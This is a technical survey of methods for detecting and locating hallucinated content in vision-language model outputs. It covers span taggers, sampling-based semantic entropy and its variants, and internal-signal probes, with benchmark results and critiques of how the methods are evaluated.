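Badly formatted output scored zero. "Overlap" measures how closely the predicted spans match the labelled ones, and "type" counts that overlap only where the error type is also right. The count term is exp(−(n − m)² ÷ m) for n predicted and m labelled spans. With four labelled spans, it is 1 for four predictions, 0.78 for five and 0.37 for six, which discourages the model from tagging too many spans.

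Jin and colleagues tested HalluScope on MHALO, a set of 2,000 answers from four datasets. The table gives F1 scores in percent. A span counts as found if it overlaps a labelled span by at least half. HALODET is an earlier specialized detector, which they retrained for the comparison.

| Model | RLHF-V (general questions) | M-HalDetect (captions) | Geo170K (geometry) | MathV360K (mathematics) | Average |
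|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope-8B | 43.7 | 45.3 | 67.1 | 74.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 36.5 | 48.6 | 66.1 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.7 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 49.5 | 40.2 |
| HALODET-4B | 28.7 | 24.7 | 34.6 | 68.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained for the task | 34.6 | 13.7 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 30.4 |

HalluScope has the best average, but most of its lead comes from geometry and mathematics. On general questions, it scores about the same as Gemini 3 Flash. Its training data came partly from these four datasets. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but HalluScope could still learn where such labels usually begin and end, which the general models could not.

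HalluScope was not trained on HalLoc captions, so its results on them are stronger evidence. It found and correctly classified 71.0 percent of the errors in those captions, compared with 61.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 60.9 percent for GPT-5.5.

Its performance varies widely between error types. On the researchers' own classification test, its F1 for calculation errors was 15.8 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for GPT-5. The test's labels are also imperfect. When three annotators checked 100 examples, the majority accepted the labels in 86.

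The explanations are better at describing the image than at suggesting corrections. Across 50 cases, annotators rated them an average of 4.6 out of 5 for being grounded in the image, 3.7 for identifying the cause and 3.4 for suggesting a useful correction. When Qwen3-VL-8B received these explanations over four rounds, its accuracy rose from 68.8 to 81.2 percent. Telling it only that its answer was wrong raised accuracy to 76.8 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on the explanations.

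### FactCheXcker: measuring tubes in chest X-rays

Checking some claims requires a measurement rather than another model's judgment. For example, when a patient has a breathing tube, radiologists measure the distance from its tip to the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. The distance should be 5 cm, give or take 2 cm. Models that write X-ray reports often get this distance wrong or report a tube that isn't there. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance and corrects the report.

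If a report places the tube 2.3 cm above the carina, GPT-4o mini turns the sentence into a request to measure that distance. A language model then writes a short program that calls ready-made functions. One function uses an image classifier to check whether there is a tube. Another uses CarinaNet, a model trained for this task, to locate the tube's tip and the carina. The program converts the distance from pixels to centimeters using the scale stored with the X-ray. The system corrects a wrong number in the report or deletes the mention of a tube that does not exist. A fixed rule checks whether the distance is between 3 and 7 cm, because GPT-4o mini could not reliably compare a number with a threshold.

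Heiman and colleagues applied the system to reports from 11 models, and the average error fell from 1.93 to 0.82 cm. GPT-4V, the general-purpose model among them, was off by more than 1.5 cm in 77.5 percent of cases before correction and 22.5 percent after. For one model, RadFM, the error rose from 0.65 to 1.04 cm. The measuring tool was off by 0.94 cm on average in a separate test, so it may well make an already accurate report worse.

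The system checks only tubes that the report mentions, so it misses any that the report omits. When the researchers ran it on every X-ray, it found more of the omitted tubes but produced many more false positives, because only 57 percent of the tubes the classifier detected were present according to the reference reports. Radiologists reviewed 20 failed measurements. In 12 of them the system had mistaken another tube for the breathing tube, in seven haze hid the carina, and in one the image was rotated.

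## Models trained to mark the wrong words

HalluScope generates text with tags around the words it classifies as wrong. Many other trained detectors instead compute the probability that each token in the answer is wrong. Each training example consists of an image, a question, an answer and labels for the wrong words.

If the apples in the kitchen photograph are red, the word "green" in the caption gets the label 1 and the correct words get 0. The detector converts its hidden state at each token into a probability p. Training adjusts the detector to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a token with label y is

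loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

A probability of 0.9 for "green" gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. After training, the detector can score new answers in a single pass, and neighbouring tokens that score above a threshold form a span.

Researchers often build such detectors from language models, whose hidden states depend only on the words so far. This is a problem for "the mug stands to the left of the bowl", because whether "left" is correct depends on the object that follows. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* describes a simple solution. The prompt includes the answer twice, so every token in the second copy can draw on the complete answer.

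### M-HalDetect and the difficulty of finding spans

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, an early dataset of this kind. InstructBLIP, an open model of the time, wrote four descriptions for each of 4,000 MSCOCO images. Ten annotators labelled parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", with "unsure" as a last resort. The "analysis" label covers subjective remarks, such as a comment that a street scene shows the vibrancy of city life.

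Giving analysis its own label was useful. When the researchers counted analysis as accurate, the detector gave it very high scores, so a description could look reliable because it was vague. A detector with three labels separated inaccurate text from the rest about as well and could also recognize analysis.

With two labels, the detector classified 84 percent of the segments correctly. However, it relied on segment boundaries marked by annotators, which would not be available for a new answer. Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024), in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, trained detectors to find the boundaries as well. Under the half-overlap rule used in the HalluScope tests, the F1 was about 32 percent, compared with 82 percent when the detectors received the spans. Some of this gap comes from annotators' inconsistency about including punctuation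 in a span.

### HalLoc and its token labels

HalLoc is much larger, with 155,953 samples, because Park and colleagues automated the labelling. They first collected wrong answers to questions about images, many of them chosen to resemble typical model errors. For example, "glass shelf" is a plausible mistake if a picture contains a glass window and a shelf. GPT-4 then took a correct text and replaced the words that answered the question with the wrong answer. If the text did not answer the question, GPT-4 added a phrase that did. Human raters checked 300 samples and found that 91 percent of the labelled tokens were false.

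The dataset distinguishes object, attribute, relationship and scene errors. HalLocalizer, the detector trained on it, combines VisualBERT, which reads text and image together, with one small classifier for each error type. It therefore gives every token four probabilities. On captions, its F1 ranged from 0.64 for attributes to 0.76 for scenes. Adding hidden states from the model that wrote the answer improved results on short answers but worsened them on captions.

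Park and colleagues also tried using LLaVA's token probabilities as a detector. For all error types together, this gave an F1 of 0.17 on captions, compared with 0.71 for HalLocalizer. On short answers to questions, both methods reached 0.95, but flagging every word would score about the same, because about 91 percent of the words in those answers are hallucinated.

### ZINA: suggesting corrections

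HalLoc labels both words in "green apples" when only the color is wrong. *ZINA*, presented at CVPR 2026, describes a system that marks only the words that need replacing, so that changing "green" to "red" corrects the caption. The system sorts errors into six categories, shown here with examples based on the kitchen photograph and each category's share of the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions.

| Category | Example | Share of GPT-4o's errors |
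|---|---|---|
| Object | "pear" for an apple | 30% |
| Attribute | "green" for red apples | 35% |
| Number | "five" for three apples | 10% |
| Text | "Café du Louvre" for "Musée du Louvre" | 12% |
| Relation | "left" for right | 8% |
| Fact | the Egyptian pyramids for the Louvre pyramid | 5% |

The researchers built VisionHall for training and testing. It contains 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images, written by twelve models ranging from early captioning systems to GPT-4o. On a crowdsourcing platform, 211 annotators marked the wrong words and their categories. The test set has 400 samples. VisionHall also includes 20,000 samples with errors that the researchers injected to train the system to suggest corrections.

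ZINA first uses a detector model to list the wrong words and their categories, and an ordinary program puts tags around those words in the original text. A reviewer model then checks each tagged word in context and suggests a replacement. In one example, "books" is corrected to "containers and boxes" in a description of what a delivery truck holds. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

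Having a program do the copying keeps the rest of the text unchanged. When GPT-4o had to copy and correct a description at the same time, it changed "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine", although the original was right.

On VisionHall, ZINA detected errors with an F1 score of 45.2 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for GPT-4o and 16.9 percent for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Much of this lead comes from splitting the task into two steps. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 21.3 percent in one step and 35.2 percent in two. When fine-tuned but still using one step, it scored 21.9 percent.

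The researchers scored the corrections with a version of F1 that gives partial credit for similar wording. ZINA scored 44.0 percent and GPT-4o 24.9 percent. On a more common measure, which compares the whole corrected description with the image and a reference text, they scored 66.1 and 65.6. These two scores are close because correction leaves most of the words in a description unchanged.

ZINA and the models it was compared with all received a detailed, human-written description of each image, which a detector would not normally have. GPT-4o scored 27.0 percent even without the image, only 2.4 points less than with it. Much of the task therefore amounts to comparing two texts. The researchers used these descriptions because they are more reliable than object detectors and text-recognition tools, but they make the VisionHall scores a poor guide to ZINA's accuracy in everyday use.

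ZINA also did well on other datasets. On MHaluBench segments, its macro-F1 was 85.8 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for UniHD. On HalLoc, *ZINA* reports better scores than HalLocalizer for three of the four error types, all except relationships. The researchers note that ZINA is slow and often misses errors, possibly because the reviewer is too cautious.

### Combining a tagger with a generator

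In *SpanCalib-VLM*, Abebe and Moslem (2026) compared two kinds of trained detector and then combined them. Their data came from SHEEP, through the SHROOM-Visions contest.

The first detector, a generator, is a fine-tuned version of the small vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B. It writes a list of wrong spans and tends to be overconfident. The second, a tagger, gives each token a probability of being wrong. It reads the question and answer with a text encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, and uses attention to bring in vectors from an image encoder.

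An extra term in the training loss penalizes the squared difference between the tagger's predicted probability and the share of annotators who marked the token, so the tagger learns to give intermediate scores where annotators disagree. Without this term, the combined system's correlation with the annotators fell from 0.41 to 0.32.

To combine the detectors, Abebe and Moslem compute a score for each character k:

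score(k) = 0.55 × P(k) + 0.45 × M(k).

P(k) is the tagger's probability. M(k) is 1 if the character lies in a span the generator proposed and 0 otherwise. A character with a tagger probability of 0.4 would score 0.67 inside a proposed span and 0.22 outside it.

The best thresholds were between 0.25 and 0.40. Every character in a span the generator proposes scores at least 0.45, so at these thresholds the tagger cannot remove those spans. It can only change their scores or add other text that it scores highly enough.

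The table gives results for 379 English answers that the researchers also used to tune the system. Overlap is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. An answer without errors counts as 1 if the detector leaves it unmarked.

| Detector | Correlation with annotators | Overlap, answers with errors | Overlap, answers without errors |
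|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger | 0.369 | 0.155 | 0.903 |
| Generator | 0.285 | 0.182 | 0.885 |
| Combined | 0.413 | 0.196 | 0.913 |

The generator located errors somewhat better, and the tagger's probabilities correlated more strongly with the annotators' judgments. Abebe and Moslem describe the stronger correlation as better calibration, but correlation does not establish this. A detector whose probabilities were always half the correct value would correlate perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

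The tagger also makes little use of the image. A version given only the text had almost the same correlation (0.368), although its overlap on answers with errors was lower (0.115). The tagger seems to have learned mainly which kinds of wording tend to be wrong. This would explain why, as the researchers report, it sometimes flags idioms and unusual but accurate details.

On the contest's English test set, the combined system's correlation was 0.32. Its overlap over all answers was 0.25, down from 0.39 on the tuning data. Vázquez and colleagues report that the contest's leading systems averaged a correlation of 0.58 and an overlap of 0.51 across four languages.

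A different mix of answers probably explains more than half of the drop in overlap. Answers without errors are much easier to score well on. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), which describes another entry, reports that they make up about a quarter of the English training data. They make up only 15.5 percent of the English test set. Even if the system had performed as well on each kind of answer as it did before, its overlap would have fallen to about 0.31.

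The tagger takes 0.19 seconds per answer and the generator 0.85 seconds, or 23 seconds if it reasons step by step first. The combined system has to run both. The tagger also reads at most 512 tokens, so it cannot check the end of a long answer.

### Injected errors and models' own errors

Injecting errors is cheaper than having people search for them, and the location of each error is known in advance. But the labels can be wrong, because a replacement may happen to be true. GPT-4 produced the data for *Hal-Eval* (2024), and about 30 percent of the annotations in a random sample did not meet the researchers' criteria.

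Injected errors may also differ from the ones models make. *HalluWord* (2026) raises this concern about HalLoc. In VisionHall, 31 percent of the models' own errors concern attributes, compared with 16 percent of the injected ones. VisionHall's researchers deliberately injected more of the rarer types.

Whitehead and colleagues tested how much injected errors help in training detectors. They took 121,000 samples in which phrases were linked to parts of an image, and had a language model that could not see the image replace some of the phrases. They trained detectors first on these samples and then on natural errors from M-HalDetect. The table shows the F1 of a detector built on LLaVA-1.6 with 13 billion parameters.

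| Answers with natural errors | Natural errors only | Injected errors first |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18.0% | 25.3% |
| 10,000 | 31.5% | 31.5% |

Injected errors were therefore a useful substitute when human labels were scarce, but they added nothing for this detector once there were 10,000 labelled answers. A detector trained on injected errors and then on 500 labelled answers still performed much worse than one trained on 10,000. Training on injected errors first and labelled answers second also worked better than mixing them, which Whitehead and colleagues attribute partly to differences between the two kinds of data.

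The way researchers inject the errors matters too. When Whitehead and colleagues replaced random stretches of text instead of phrases linked to the image, the detector did worse at every data size. With 10,000 labelled answers, it did worse than with no injected errors. Replacing the image-linked phrases with random ones also hurt performance, mainly when there were few labelled answers.

OpenAI's o3-mini inserted linked errors into correct descriptions for ZINA's training data and recorded the links, because one natural error often leads to another. A program then made varied examples by deleting some errors along with those that depended on them. ZINA's F1 fell from 45.2 to 37.9 percent when the researchers changed the deletion rule in a way they suspect left more unrelated errors.

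Two studies outside image description trained detectors only on injected errors and tested them on real ones. *HalluGen* (2025) concerns models that restore degraded images. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on injected errors that conflicted with the input, 0.77 on injected errors that did not, and 0.73 on the output of real models. The detector in *HalluPeer* (2026) looked for false statements in scientific peer reviews. It found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews, with a false-positive rate of 22.1 percent. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms. Detectors trained on injected errors can therefore find real ones, but testing them on other injected errors may overstate how well they will work in use.

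Natural errors have a similar limitation, since they come from particular models. M-HalDetect contains only InstructBLIP's errors, but Gunjal and colleagues found that the detector they trained on it also helped other models. When it chose the best of 16 descriptions of each image, the share of accurate content rose from 48 to 71 percent for mPLUG-Owl and from 81 to 83 percent for LLaVA.

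## Comparing answers across repeated and altered runs

Some detectors run the same model several times, on the original question or on altered versions of it, and compare the answers. If the answers keep changing, the model probably has little basis for any of them. These detectors need neither labelled errors nor a separate model to check claims.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed this idea for text models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Suppose a user asks what the postcard in the kitchen photograph shows. The detector samples ten answers at a fairly high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Six answers name the Louvre pyramid, three name the Egyptian pyramids and one describes a greenhouse.

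The detector then groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "the Louvre pyramid" and "It shows the pyramid at the Louvre" form one group. A language model judges this by comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

Finally, the detector computes the entropy of the groups, where p is a group's share of the answers:

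H = −Σ p log p

For the split of 6, 3 and 1, using natural logarithms, this gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, and ten answers that all differ in meaning have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings of one correct answer would also score 2.30.

Counting answers in this way requires only their text, so it works with black-box access. The full version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

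The entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not whether a particular answer is correct, so it is 0.90 whether the user received the answer about the Louvre or the one about Egypt. RadFlag, one of the methods in the endoscopy comparison, instead measures the share of sampled answers that disagree with the one the user received. Its score would be 0.4 for the Louvre answer and 0.7 for the Egypt answer.

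Across 30 combinations of text models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed over exact wordings reached 0.69, as did a probe trained on the models' hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues split longer answers into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies across each claim's questions.

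### Blurring the image and rewording the question

Sampling may not reveal uncertainty if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024), an early adaptation of this approach to vision-language models, therefore altered the input as well. It blurred the image to five degrees and used a small language model to reword the question five times, with increasing freedom. The vision-language model answered each of the five pairs of blurred image and reworded question, and the detector flagged the original answer if the entropy of the new answers exceeded 1.

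Using natural logarithms, five answers that split 3, 1 and 1 by meaning have an entropy of 0.95, and five that split 2, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 1.05. The detector would therefore flag an answer only when no three of the five answers have the same meaning.

The table shows the share of answers that each method classified correctly, averaged over the ten models in the study.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty |
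|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet (free-form) | 65.3% | 71.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench (free-form) | 62.3% | 72.0% |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | 72.8% | 75.4% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without the base rates. If a model answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, a detector that never flagged anything would also be right 90 percent of the time.

The method's accuracy depends on which model rewords the questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Vet, accuracy was 82.1 percent with a three-billion-parameter model, 73.4 percent with a seven-billion-parameter model, which tended to add unnecessary details, and 50.9 percent with a half-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues compared these models on the same 218 questions they used to report their results, so 82.1 percent may be somewhat optimistic.

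### VASE: contrasting clear and distorted images

Altering medical images is riskier, because a strong change can hide the finding that the question is about, while the model may ignore a weak change. *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, VASE, that uses both weak and strong changes. The model answers the question ten times for slightly cropped, rotated or brightened copies of the image, then ten more times for a copy distorted with noise.

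The detector groups all 20 answers by meaning. If P is the distribution over the groups for the clear copies and Q is the distribution for the noisy copy, VASE is the entropy of

softmax((1 + α)P − αQ),

with α set to 1. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Subtracting Q reduces the weight of answers that the model gives even when it can't see the image well.

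Suppose the clear copies again produce a split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the noisy copy produces the same split, VASE is 1.08. If the noisy copy instead shifts most answers to Egypt, making the split 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, VASE falls to 0.97. The score is lower because the answer about the Louvre now appears to depend on the image, which makes it somewhat less likely to be a hallucination.

The improvement over semantic entropy was modest. With CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.865 to 0.878 on open-ended questions from MIMIC-Diff-VQA and from 0.730 to 0.765 on VQA-RAD, a smaller radiology set. Most of the gain came from the contrast with the noisy image. Using slight changes to the image without that contrast lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-Diff-VQA to 0.863.

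Liao and colleagues later extended the method to written reports and called the extension UniVRSE. It scores a report claim by claim, much as Farquhar and colleagues do with long texts. Across three models and two sets of chest X-rays, its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.82.

### How many answers to sample and how to group them

*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) tested the main design choices for these methods on VQA-RAD and 500 questions about endoscopy images. A language model labelled the answers as right or wrong. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, on VQA-RAD with the default prompt. VASE needs a noisy counterpart for each sample, so it uses twice as many answers as the column heading indicates.

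| Samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| RadFlag | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| VASE | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy can't detect hallucinations from one sample, because a single answer always forms a single group. All three methods improve little after 10 to 15 samples. VASE has no advantage over semantic entropy here when both use the same number of generated answers. It scores 0.73 with five clear and five noisy samples, the same as semantic entropy with ten ordinary samples. In many other settings, VASE was the best of the three.

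Gautam and colleagues also compared two ways of grouping answers. One uses a language model to check whether the answers imply each other. The other converts each answer into a vector and groups answers whose vectors are similar, which takes much less computation for large samples. The vector method often worked better for short labels, while the implication method often worked better for full sentences. The vector method doesn't explicitly check for contradictions, so it might group "left lung" with "right lung".

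Adding the question to each answer before grouping can help when the answer is only "yes" or "no", but it can also make different answers look alike. For Qwen2.5-VL's short labels on VQA-RAD, adding the question lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy with vector grouping from 0.78 to 0.65.

The wording of the prompt also affected how well semantic entropy detected errors. With 30 samples and grouping by implication, its AUROC was 0.79 when the prompt asked for a minimal label and 0.71 when it asked for one sentence. These figures describe different sets of errors, because the prompt also changes which answers are wrong. Differences between models were larger. On the endoscopy images, the best AUROC was 0.89, for Qwen2.5-VL, while semantic entropy fell as low as 0.52 for MedGemma, Google's medical model.

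### Scoring one answer with and without the image

A detector can also keep the answer fixed and measure how its probability changes when the image is missing. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) uses two scoring passes to do this. The model computes the probability of every token in the finished answer, once with the image and question and once with the question alone.

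For an answer r of L tokens, an image v and a question q, the evidence gain is

G = log P(r | v, q) − log P(r | q).

By Bayes' rule, this also measures how much more probable the image becomes given the answer. The detector combines G with σ, the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities when the image is present:

score = σ × (1 + |G| ÷ L).

Suppose the answer is "three green apples", with one token per word and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Then σ is 0.71. If "green" has a probability of 0.4 without the image and the other two probabilities do not change, G is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or −0.69, and the score is 0.87.

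The formula ignores the sign of G. If "green" instead had a probability of 0.1 without the image, so that the image made it more likely, the score would still be 0.87. The paper describes weak sensitivity to the image as a sign of hallucination, but its score rises with sensitivity. Asadi and colleagues argue that a large shift can show that the model has difficulty reconciling the image with what it would predict without it. A one-token answer has a σ of zero, and therefore a score of zero, unless the calculation includes another token such as the end marker.

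The tests covered four medical models and questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, a collection of pathology images. The score's average AUROC across 16 settings was 0.679, compared with 0.596 for VASE and 0.574 for semantic entropy. But σ alone reached 0.670 and |G| ÷ L alone reached 0.590, so most of the performance comes from measuring how uneven the token probabilities are, which doesn't require removing the image.

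The labels are another reason for some doubt about these results. They come from GREEN, a model that compares an answer with a reference answer and counts matching findings and errors. Liao and colleagues checked GREEN by hand on 100 answers from VQA-RAD and 100 from PathVQA, all written by the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision. GREEN was correct on 93 of the VQA-RAD answers but only 76 of the PathVQA answers. In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, the largest advantage over VASE (0.820 versus 0.532) was also for HuatuoGPT-Vision on PathVQA.

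### Hiding the parts of the image the model uses most

*VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) hides only the visual tokens that receive the most attention, a less drastic change than removing the whole image. It first measures each decoder layer's attention to the image and selects the consecutive half of the layers with the highest total. In these layers, it hides the most-attended 10 percent of visual tokens at every step of generation.

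The model produces ten normal answers and ten answers with tokens hidden. After grouping the answers, the detector compares the two distributions, P and P′, using cosine similarity. If the similarity is at least 0.95, it averages them. Otherwise, it computes 2P − P′, as VASE does. It then applies softmax to the result and takes the entropy.

With Hulu-4B, a medical model, VIHD had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 on all questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for VASE. Its average advantage was smaller with a second model, Lingshu-7B, at 3.2 percentage points. Hiding the tokens that received the most attention beat hiding random ones by 7.4 points on VQA-RAD. Unlike semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty, VIHD requires access to the model's attention.

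### Training a classifier on the difference

*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) uses image removal to check individual words in captions. LLaVA-1.5 described 2,000 images, and three object detectors checked the objects it mentioned. If a sentence mentioned a false object, a program labelled most of the words in that sentence as inaccurate. The researchers ran each caption through the model with and without the image, subtracted the hidden states, and trained a small classifier on the difference.

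| Classifier input | F1 for inaccurate tokens |
|---|---|
| Hidden state with the image | 0.661 |
| Hidden state without the image | 0.638 |
| Difference between the two | 0.717 |

The difference works best, but the hidden state without the image also does surprisingly well. Sun and colleagues think the classifier partly learns where in a caption errors tend to occur, because false objects are more common near the end. This pattern may not carry over to other tasks.

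They also used the classifier to remove sentences as LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions. At a strict setting, the share of captions with a false object fell from 47.2 to 16.2 percent. But the captions became shorter, falling from 89 to 55 words on average, and mentioned 61.1 percent of the objects in the images, down from 79.5 percent.

### What the checks cost

The table shows the work each method does after the model has produced its original answer, using the settings from the studies above.

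| Method | New answers | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Grouping by meaning |
| VL-Uncertainty | 5 | Five rewordings, grouping by meaning |
| VASE | 20 | Altering images, grouping by meaning |
| VIHD | 20 | Reading and masking attention, grouping by meaning |
| Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain | 0 | Two scoring passes |
| Classifier by Sun and colleagues | 0 | One or two scoring passes, prior training |

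A scoring pass is much faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of producing them one at a time. Grouping also requires another model, which in the worst case has to compare all 45 pairs of ten answers in both directions. VIHD took 11.59 seconds per question on an Nvidia A100 processor, and VASE took 11.55. Those times may be acceptable for a medical report but are slow for a chatbot.

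The methods that use less compute require more access to the model. Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain, for example, requires the probabilities of a fixed answer under two different inputs, so it cannot be used through an interface that returns probabilities only for newly generated text.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

Sampling can detect errors only when wrong answers vary. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical correct ones, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit semantic entropy to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it is not suited to consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

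A detector can have a good AUROC despite this weakness. Suppose every correct answer has an entropy of zero, 70 percent of wrong answers have a higher entropy, and the other 30 percent are consistent errors, which also have an entropy of zero. Each consistent error ties with every correct answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so the score is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. The detector would still miss all the consistent errors, 30 percent of the total, at any threshold that did not flag every answer.

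Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations make up a large share of errors, because semantic entropy outperformed probes that could also detect other kinds of error. But their evidence comes from older text models. When Chen and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Hulu-4B, it did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.49 on VQA-RAD and 0.47 on VQA-Med-2019. RadFlag scored exactly 0.50, as a detector would if it rated every answer the same. This may be because Hulu-4B's answers hardly varied between samples.

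Altering the input helps detect a hallucination only if it changes the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a model that repeats an error under ordinary sampling but gives varied answers once they blur the image and reword the question. However, a model that mistakes the Louvre pyramid for an Egyptian one could easily make the same mistake when the picture is blurred.

VASE cannot detect such an error either. If all 20 answers name Egypt, they form one group and the score is zero, even though adding noise to the image did not change the answer. If the clear copies all led to "Louvre" and the noisy ones all to "Egypt", the score would be 0.19, so the answer that depends on the image would look slightly more suspect than the one that does not. Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain can fail in a similar way, because σ is close to zero when the model gives every word of a wrong answer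 about the same high probability.

Asking the model a different kind of question can expose some of these errors. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 descriptions and then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "no" in about 10 percent of cases, and the object detectors tended not to find those objects either. The check needs only one short answer per object, but it will not help if the model makes the same mistake in both tasks.

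### Correct answers that do vary

The detector can wrongly flag correct answers when it sorts them into different groups. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the detector put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Entropy over exact wordings gave the right result in this case.

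Open questions cause a similar problem. If a user asks a model to name one thing on the kitchen table, "apples", "a mug" and "a postcard" may all be correct. Ten correct answers split 4, 3 and 3 have an entropy of 1.09, higher than the 0.90 in the first example, where four of the ten answers were wrong. Narrower questions reduce this risk, which is why Farquhar and colleagues write a specific question for each claim in a long text. When they regenerated sentences from a biography instead, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession.

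Changes to the image can also change the correct answer. Flipping the kitchen photograph horizontally moves the mug to the other side of the bowl, and cropping may remove it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell from 72.5 percent for semantic entropy on the unaltered input to 71.6 percent with flipping and 64.7 percent with part of the image erased.

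## Reading the model's internal signals

White-box detectors read the model's internal signals while it generates an answer, so they can work without repeated answers. Some apply a fixed formula to these signals and need no training. Others are probes, small classifiers trained on labelled answers to recognize patterns that accompany errors.

### Attention to the image

Suppose a model describes the kitchen photograph as "a bowl with apples and a banana". If it added the banana because the two fruits often appear together, that word may depend less on the image than "apples" does. SVAR, a method from 2025, tests for this by adding up the attention that an object word gives to the image. In the version for LLaVA-1.5 described in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, the formula is

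SVAR = (1 ÷ H) × Σ a(l, h, i),

where a(l, h, i) is the weight that attention head h in layer l gives to visual token i, and H is the number of heads in a layer. The sum covers all heads, all visual tokens and layers 5 to 18. Attention weights add up to 1, so each of these 14 layers contributes at most 1. If "apples" gave the image 30 percent of its attention on average and "banana" gave it 20 percent, their scores would be 4.2 and 2.8. A low score makes an object suspect.

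The Prelim Attention Score, developed partly by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses a model's attention to the words already in its answer to detect hallucinations. The idea is that a model that ignores the image tends to infer new objects from its own earlier words. For example, it might add a banana after writing "a bowl with apples".

Neither total shows whether the model attended to the right place or recognized what was there. The word "banana", for example, could get a high SVAR score because the model attended strongly to a yellowish patch on one of the apples.

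### The logit lens

The logit lens gives some idea of what the model has recognized in each part of the image. To compute the probabilities of the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by an output matrix W and applies softmax to the resulting scores, called logits. The logit lens does the same with a hidden state h from another layer or position:

softmax(W h).

The most likely words at a visual token often describe the part of the picture that the token covers. For example, patches inside the bowl might give "apple" or "red".

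A method called Internal Confidence applies the lens to every visual token and takes the object word's highest probability across all of them. If "apple" reaches 0.4 somewhere in the picture and "banana" never exceeds 0.01, "banana" is suspect. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens in a 24 × 24 grid, so the lens also shows which parts of the picture support a word.

The readings can mislead because the model uses its output matrix only after the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same content differently. They can also mislead when a patch gives a high probability to a synonym and a low one to the word in the answer. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems as limitations of its method, which builds on the logit lens.

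### Similarity between words and patches

Another method, ContextualLens, directly compares the hidden state of an answer word with the hidden states at the image patches. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

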